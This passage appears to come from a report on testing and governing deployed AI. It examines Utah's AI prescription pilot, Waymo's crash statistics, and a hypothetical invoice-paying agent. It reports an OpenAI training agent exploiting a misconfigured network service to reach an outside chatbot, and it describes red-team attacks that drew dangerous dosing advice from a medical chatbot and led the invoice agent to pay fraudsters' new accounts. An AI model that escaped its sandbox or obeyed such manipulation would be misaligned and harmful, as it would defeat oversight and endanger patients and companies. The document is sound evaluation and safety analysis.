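These numbers are totals for the whole pilot, but later accounts apply them to each group of medicines. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Deseret News (2026) reported that the first phase would end only after 250 renewals in each of nine classes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies both the 250 and the 1,000 to each group. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the difference.

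The stricter version is much more informative. If the nine classes were equally common, 250 patients would provide only about 28 renewals per class. By the zero-failure calculation, if none of 28 renewals is unsafe, the unsafe rate in that class could still be about 10%, while 250 renewals lower that limit to 1.2%. The list includes both vitamin supplements and blood thinners, so a good result for one class is weak evidence about another.

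The agreement also names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the system must reach. The state can therefore see a result of 91% without having decided beforehand whether that is enough.

### What the 91% and the 97% measure

The main evidence before launch was a comparison of the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care consultations, which Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. But deciding what is wrong with a new patient is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pre-launch evidence limited.

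The state published data on the first five months of renewals in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains what each percentage is a share of. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that gives roughly:

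| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated the case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Physician disagreed | 65 (wanted more information) | 87 (overly cautious) |
| Total | 720 | 280 |

The physician and the AI therefore agreed on about 85% of all cases. A disagreement could mean an unnecessary escalation, which delays a patient's medicine, or an unsuitable renewal, which could harm the patient. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would shorten delays, but the 91% was measured before any such change.

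When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Doctronic's public figure of 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That is about 698 of the 720 recommendations in the table, so the second physician agreed with the AI on about 43 of the 65 disputed ones.

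A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The FDA rejects the same practice for diagnostic tests. If second physicians had also read the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 622 of the 720, or 86%. The 97% is the share of renewals that at least one physician accepted, not an accuracy rate.

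The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged recommendations the AI had already made. The American College of Physicians warned that clinicians may place undue trust in such recommendations. A blind comparison, in which physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, would show how much seeing it first affects their decisions.

### The red-team finding

In March 2026, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that Mindgard, a company that sells security tests for AI, had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice, including a wrong dose of a strong painkiller. One of the researchers called the chatbot one of the easiest targets of his career. Mindgard had alerted Doctronic in January and said the flaws remained after Doctronic twice closed the support ticket.

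Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that a chatbot's unsafe text "doesn’t authorize a prescription". He said the Utah system takes medicines from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has prescribed and checks doses against outside databases. It excludes controlled substances whatever the conversation contains. Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The state considered the pilot's safeguards adequate for typical users and called independent red teaming valuable.

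Pavelle's argument is sound, but it covers only some of the possible harm. A fixed rule outside the language model is hard to manipulate through conversation, like the invoice company's rule that money can go only to verified accounts. However, Axios noted that a malicious user might influence the refill recommendation or the medical summary within a session. The rules would still block an opioid, but they might not block a blood thinner for someone whose summary leaves out a recent bleed. Pavelle doubted that many people would want to misuse the listed drugs, but that concerns how often attacks will happen rather than whether they would work.

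This adversarial test was of a different product, and the news reports do not say how many attempts were made, so nobody can use it to calculate an attack success rate for the Utah system. A direct test would use a copy of that system with a simulated pharmacy and count how often an attack produces a renewal that a fully informed physician would refuse.

### What the system may not see

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. In an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Such a patient is an edge case because the request is honest and the prescription was right when a doctor wrote it.

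Some changes show up only in blood tests. Nonalgorithmic describes an article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues (2026), who found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The system asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient may not know the results or what they mean.

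The state accepted much of this criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, explains that the dispensing record shows which medicines a patient collected, while a full health record may also show falling kidney function or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term disease, which the pilot treats.

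The office's defence is that ordinary renewals often rely on equally little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. The disagreement is partly about which human baseline to use. The office compares the AI with renewals as they often happen, while critics compare it with a doctor who knows the patient. The office's comparison is the right one for deciding whether patients would be worse off than they are now. But the office had little data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and it admitted that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information the AI lacks, for example from talking to the patient in person or doing a physical examination.

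The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. A requirement would exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drug list and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, it wanted a recent blood test on file. That seems inconsistent with its earlier argument that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

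The physicians' 91% can't settle the dispute, because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a kidney test was missing, both the AI and the reviewer could overlook the problem. In the other 9% of cases, reviewers asked for more information, sometimes laboratory results, so they noticed at least some of the gaps. Reconciliation would be a better test. The state could obtain full health records for a random sample of consenting patients, including those whose renewals everyone approved, and check whether the records contain a reason to refuse.

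### The figures to September

In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the system received 2,317 refill requests from January to September and completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed raised a safety concern, and in each of these both physicians disagreed with the AI.

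The 600 are about a quarter of all 2,317 requests, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the May data. The two percentages may have different denominators. For example, a request that fails the identity check could be counted among the 2,317 but never go to the AI for a decision.

The rate of unsafe recommendations also depends on the denominator. Thirteen out of 600 would be 2.2% (95% interval 1.3% to 3.7%), whereas 13 out of 2,317 would be 0.6%. The second rate is probably too low, because its denominator includes requests that the AI never recommended for renewal. Both rates are consistent with the 97%, which implies that both physicians withheld approval from about 3% of recommendations.

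Doctronic also reports no adverse events. In the first phase, however, a physician has to authorise every renewal, which should have stopped the 13. The lack of adverse events is therefore evidence about the AI and the physician together. It can't show what would happen in the second phase, when patients get the medicine before a physician looks at the case.

The numbers are also small for deciding to remove that check. If the first phase requires 250 completed renewals in each of nine classes, it needs 2,250 in all, nearly four times as many as the AI had completed by September. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

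In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members had already called for immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Their review was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it was not evidence that the second would be safe. The state has since begun its own review of Doctronic's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians.

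### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo's evidence comes from far more use. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls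 On The Same Day* (2026).

The crash comparison divides injury crashes by miles driven, so a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. Measuring closure failures would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered and what share they handled wrongly.

Even a failure that sometimes hurts people can barely change the average injury rate. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, so an 82% reduction leaves 0.72. Suppose also that Waymo's cars meet a confusing closure once every 100,000 miles, drive into one in ten of them, and injure someone in one in twenty of those cases. The cars would be a serious danger to road workers behind the cones, but the failure would add only 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 81%.

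### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo can't randomly assign trips to its cars or human drivers, so its researchers build a benchmark from public records. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They take police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and divide the number of vehicles involved by the estimated miles people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, then adjust for where in each city the Waymo cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. They count Waymo's own crashes regardless of who was to blame.

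The researchers also correct for crashes that people never report to the police, using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This raises the human crash rate by nearly half. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, the advantage without it would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

Insurance claims point the same way. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer vehicles don't explain much of the difference. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, but Waymo staff took part in both studies.

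The benchmark leaves out several things that matter for the freeway decision:

- **Freeways.** The 2025 study excluded them. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles probably come from city streets.
- **Dangerous acts without an injury.** In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A near miss of that kind doesn't appear in the injury rate.
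- **Careful drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.
- **Deaths.** RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that cars would need 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human one. Waymo's mileage has only just reached that scale.

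Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that besides achieving a better average, a car company has to avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians or road workers. Waymo's crash record is in effect its reply, and it is a strong one. If the 82% is roughly right, replacing its cars with average human drivers on the same streets would injure more people.

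### What the averages could not settle

In both cases, the favourable figure came from ordinary use. Few of Utah's patients were trying to deceive the AI, so the 91% couldn't measure its resistance to attack. Most of Waymo's miles contained no closed freeway, so the 82% couldn't measure how the cars behave at one. More patients or miles of the same kind would make the figures more precise without answering either question.

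The failures were equally weak evidence against the averages. Mindgard's attack doesn't show that physicians disagreed with the AI more often than the state reported. The incidents at the closure don't show that Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do, so citing them to dismiss the 82% is as mistaken as doing the reverse.

Waymo's average is stronger evidence than Doctronic's. Waymo counted harm to people over a very large distance, with nobody in the driver's seat to prevent a mistake. Doctronic had only a small number of cases, in which it counted how often its system agreed with its own physicians, who could still stop a bad renewal. If Utah wants evidence as direct as Waymo's, it will have to track what happens to patients after their renewals and compare the results with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

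## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

The company has now tested the invoice agent in all four ways. Because of the edge-case results, it has left credit notes and three-decimal currencies with the clerks, so the revised release claim covers 191,800 invoices a year. The company also set a pass mark for attacks before the red team started. Suppose these are the final results:

| Question | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
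|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent make severe errors? | None in 2,995 independent trials | Upper limit below 1 in 1,000 | Pass |
| Is it about as accurate as the clerks? | Wrong on 3.5% of invoices, against the clerks' 4% | Upper limit less than one point above the clerks | Pass |
| Can attackers obtain a payment? | Yes, for four of 40 goals within 100 attempts at each | None of the 40 | Fail |

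The second result comes from a paired test on 3,925 invoices. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points better than the clerks to 0.2 points worse. In all four successful attacks, the agent sent money to an account that the company had never used for that supplier.

### Three decision rules

The company could require the agent to pass every test. Then a good result on one test can't offset a bad result on another, and nobody has to agree on how to weight the tests. Adding tests also can't raise a bad agent's chance of passing. If its severe-error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of passing the severe-error test, so its chance of passing all the tests is at most 5%.

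But good agents will often fail. If a good agent has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it will pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). To give it an 80% chance overall, each test needs a power of about 95%, which means larger samples. The rule also rejects the invoice agent outright, even though its known problem is limited to new bank accounts.

A weighted score combines all the results into one number. This is handy for ranking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria, which would be hard to compare one by one. For a release decision, however, an average can hide a severe failure. Suppose the score is the average of the share of invoices handled correctly and the share of attack goals resisted:

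| | Invoices correct | Attack goals resisted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96% | 40 of 40 (100%) | 98% |
| Agent B | 98.5% | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 98% |

Agent B makes about 4,800 fewer errors a year, which saves $48,000 if each costs $10 to correct. But if fraudsters discover its one weak goal, the 20 attack campaigns the company expects each year could cost it nearly $1 million. Weighting by money instead of percentages would be better, but the company would have to guess how many fraudsters will find the weakness.

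The third rule is to write a safety case, an argument that links each part of the release claim to evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, which other safety-critical industries already use. A short one for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What could still make it false |
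|---|---|---|
| Severe errors on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices | None in 2,995 random invoices | Next year's invoices differ from last year's |
| Error rate less than one point above the clerks' | 3.5% against 4% in a paired test | The graders misunderstand an accounting rule |
| Credit notes go to a clerk | All 299 test cases did | A supplier labels a credit note as an invoice |
| Suppliers can't instruct the agent | Attackers reached four of 40 goals | The evidence already refutes it |

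A safety case shows which parts of the claim no test covers and which part failed. But a skilled writer can make thin evidence sound convincing, and the writer usually works for the organisation that wants the release, so someone else should write the case against release. OpenAI also acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

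The company can combine the rules. It should treat the pass marks as hard limits, use a safety case to decide what to do when the agent misses one, and use weighted scores only to choose between agents that have passed.

### Why a restricted release makes sense

If the company holds the agent back, its clerks keep doing all the work and making more errors than the agent would. If it releases the agent without restrictions, it should expect to lose between $100,000 and $1 million a year to fraud, depending on whether fraudsters learn which goals are weak.

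A restricted release avoids most of both costs. The payment software holds every payment to a new or changed bank account until a clerk has called the supplier on a number already on file. If 4,000 invoices a year need this and each takes ten minutes, the calls take about 670 hours, less than half of one full-time job. The agent still pays nearly 188,000 invoices without approval.

The hold works because all four successful attacks needed a new account. It would not stop a supplier from billing for goods that never arrived and being paid into its existing account. Attacks of that type failed in testing, but the testers made only 100 attempts at each goal, so the company also needs other controls, such as matching invoices to delivery records.

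The release claim also has to change. The new claim should be that the agent pays only into verified accounts, and that the payment software enforces this whatever the agent decides.

### Testing the restriction

The testers should repeat the four successful attacks on the complete system, counting a success only if money leaves the company. They should then attack the hold, for example by moving a fraudster's account into the record of a supplier that a clerk has already verified. They should also check that payments are held when the verification service is switched off, and that an honest supplier who changes banks still gets paid on time.

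The clerks are part of the restriction, so the testers have to measure how many fraudulent changes the clerks catch. If each attempt at a weak goal has a 5% chance of making the agent propose a payment to the fraudster, the clerks will see about five such proposals in 100 attempts, and the fraudster needs them to approve only one.

| Share of fraudulent proposals that clerks catch | Fraudster's chance if attempts continue | Fraudster's chance if the first catch blocks all further changes |
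|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 10% |
| 99% | 5% | 1% |

At a 90% catch rate, about eight of 20 campaigns would still succeed, costing $400,000 a year. If the clerks catch 99% and the company freezes a supplier's bank details after the first fraudulent request, the expected loss falls to about $10,000.

To show a catch rate above 99%, the clerks must catch all of 299 planted changes. The testers should mix these with real changes over several months. Even then, the test may overstate how well the clerks perform later, because they will be more alert when they see a fake every day than when they see one a year.

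### Which tests to run first

If one failed test is enough to send the agent back to the engineers, the company can save money by starting with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of finding a fault that stops the release. For two tests with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of finding such a fault, the average cost is *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ if the first test comes first, and *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁ if the second does. The first order is cheaper whenever *c*₁/*q*₁ is smaller than *c*₂/*q*₂.

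| Test | Cost | Chance of stopping the release | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated edge cases | $1,000 | 40% | $2,500 |
| Replay against the ledger | $20,000 | 30% | $67,000 |
| Red teaming | $60,000 | 30% | $200,000 |
| Live comparison with clerks | $100,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 |

In this order, a round of testing costs $67,600 on average. In the reverse order, it costs about $167,000.

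A silent run should start ahead of its place in the order, even if other tests might make it unnecessary, because it needs to cover at least one month-end. A day of informal attacks is also worthwhile at the design stage, because a flaw in how the agent receives bank details is much easier to fix before engineers have built everything else around it.

### Fixing the agent until it passes

Suppose the agent's true severe-error rate is 3 in 1,000, and the first test of 2,995 invoices reveals nine severe errors. Engineers write a rule for each of the nine suppliers involved, and the agent then passes the same test perfectly. On new invoices it could still make about 575 severe errors a year, because the rules help only with those nine suppliers.

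As with the replay, the old invoices can show whether a fix worked, but the final test needs new ones. Someone outside the engineering team should keep the new invoices and report only the type of failure until the company has decided whether to release the system.

Unlimited retesting is unsafe even with fresh invoices, because an agent exactly at the severe-error limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds. The company can decide in advance to allow at most three rounds and divide the usual 5% risk among them. Each round then needs about 4,100 clean trials instead of 2,995.

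### What to repeat after a change

The release decision applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and data. A template from METR (2025), based on the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, has developers define in advance which events trigger a light evaluation and which a full one. For the invoice agent, the list could be:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All four |
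| Edited instructions | Known and new attacks, edge cases near the edited rule, and a small replay |
| New tool or permission | Attacks through that tool, tool failures, and checks of what the agent changed |
| New data source or file format | Replay, silent run, and attacks hidden in the new data |
| Changed payment rule | Attacks on the rule, and ordinary invoices that it might block |

When the model changes, the testers should run the old and new versions on the same invoices and examine each one where the results differ. Both versions might get 965 of 1,000 right, even though the new one fails on 20 invoices that the old one handled correctly. If all 20 come from the company's largest supplier, the unchanged average is not a good reason to release the new version.

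Light tests detect only large problems. A clean run of 299 invoices rules out a severe-error rate above 1 in 100, ten times the company's limit. Several small changes could each pass such a test while together making the agent much worse, so the company also needs a full retest at fixed intervals. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI similarly reconsiders its EU safety reports at least every six months and revises them sooner if further training or new integrations raise the risk.

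A vendor may also replace the model without the company's involvement. The contract should require notice and let the company keep the old version until it has finished testing. If that is impossible, a clerk should approve every payment in the meantime.

### Releasing in stages and withdrawing

The company can reduce human checking in steps, as in Utah's prescription pilot. It can keep the $500 limit from the live trial at first, then raise it to $10,000 and finally remove it. A cap on total daily payments limits the damage from a fault that nobody notices overnight.

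If half the invoices are under $500, the agent will make 2,995 payments in about eight working days. That is too soon to move to the next stage, because suppliers send statements monthly and some errors will show up only when those arrive. Each stage should therefore have a minimum length, perhaps two months, as well as a minimum number of payments.

The criteria for withdrawal should also be numerical. Suppose the company decides to stop the agent if it makes a second severe error within its first 3,000 payments. An agent with a true severe error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 4% chance of being stopped, while an agent at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has an 80% chance. A single payment to an unverified account should stop the agent immediately, because it means the restriction has failed.

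Stopping an AI system can take longer than detecting a problem with it. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The invoice agent would make roughly 240 payments in that time.

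OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on a stop function in each researcher's program. The invoice company could similarly let a duty manager revoke the agent's access to the bank, and should rehearse doing so. It also needs to keep enough trained clerks to take back about 770 invoices a day, because it can't really withdraw the agent if it has dismissed everyone who could do the work.

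### Who decides

The manager whose budget benefits from the agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the invoice company, the finance director could own the risk and decide whether to release the agent, a risk manager could monitor it, an internal auditor could check the evidence independently, and the board could oversee all three.

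*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed chart of who is responsible at each stage, along with interview questions and a report template for outside assessors. The researchers tried these on two real systems, one of which tags business documents at a large company, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, but say that larger and longer studies are needed to establish how useful the method is in practice.

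Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, although EU law requires leading AI developers to have such a policy.

### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, each move to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as bypassing security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI uses an automated system to attack its most advanced models, and outside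 evaluators test the most capable ones.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as dangerous if it can't rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold. In a record similar to a safety case, it also writes down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

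A developer can therefore respond to a dangerous result by releasing the model with restrictions rather than withholding it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it needed stronger safeguards for release.

These rules require adversarial tests, and the replays and tests for specific failures cover some edge cases. Human ability helps define the danger thresholds, such as whether a model matches an expert on complex tasks. But OpenAI doesn't have to show that a model does a customer's work as well as the customer's staff. The rules also leave reconciliation with a customer's records to the customer.

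Outsiders have limited ways to check that OpenAI follows its rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

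### What the law requires

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that internal or independent outside testers may do it.

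The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers who sign it must use methods that bring out a model's full abilities and match both what likely misusers could do and how the model is expected to be used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

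METR's template reflects the Code's three scientific standards. Internal validity means a result is due to the model and not a mistake in the test, external validity means it also holds outside the test, and reproducibility means others can obtain it again. The template includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which overlaps with edge-case testing. RAND calls its own suggestions for meeting the three standards preliminary.

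Following the Code doesn't guarantee legal protection. Only following official harmonised standards creates a presumption that a developer complies, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement began in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*).

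The Act has further rules for "high-risk" uses, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that pays a company's own suppliers probably isn't in that category.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws let developers choose their tests but require them to disclose how they assess catastrophic risk, so the public can judge whether the method is adequate.

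US federal policy is less clear. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the beginning of June 2026 (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order calls for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But within two weeks the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July, so Lawfare considers the system a licensing regime in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so the public doesn't know which tests the government runs.

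| Rule | Adversarial | Edge cases | Reconciliation | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own rules | Required | Partly required | Left to customers | Only for danger thresholds |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Required | Partly, through open-ended testing | Not specified | Not specified |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
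| US access framework | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

These rules mainly address catastrophes. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A model can satisfy every rule in the table and still pay an invoice twice, so the invoice company has to reconcile the model's output with existing records and compare it with the clerks' work itself.
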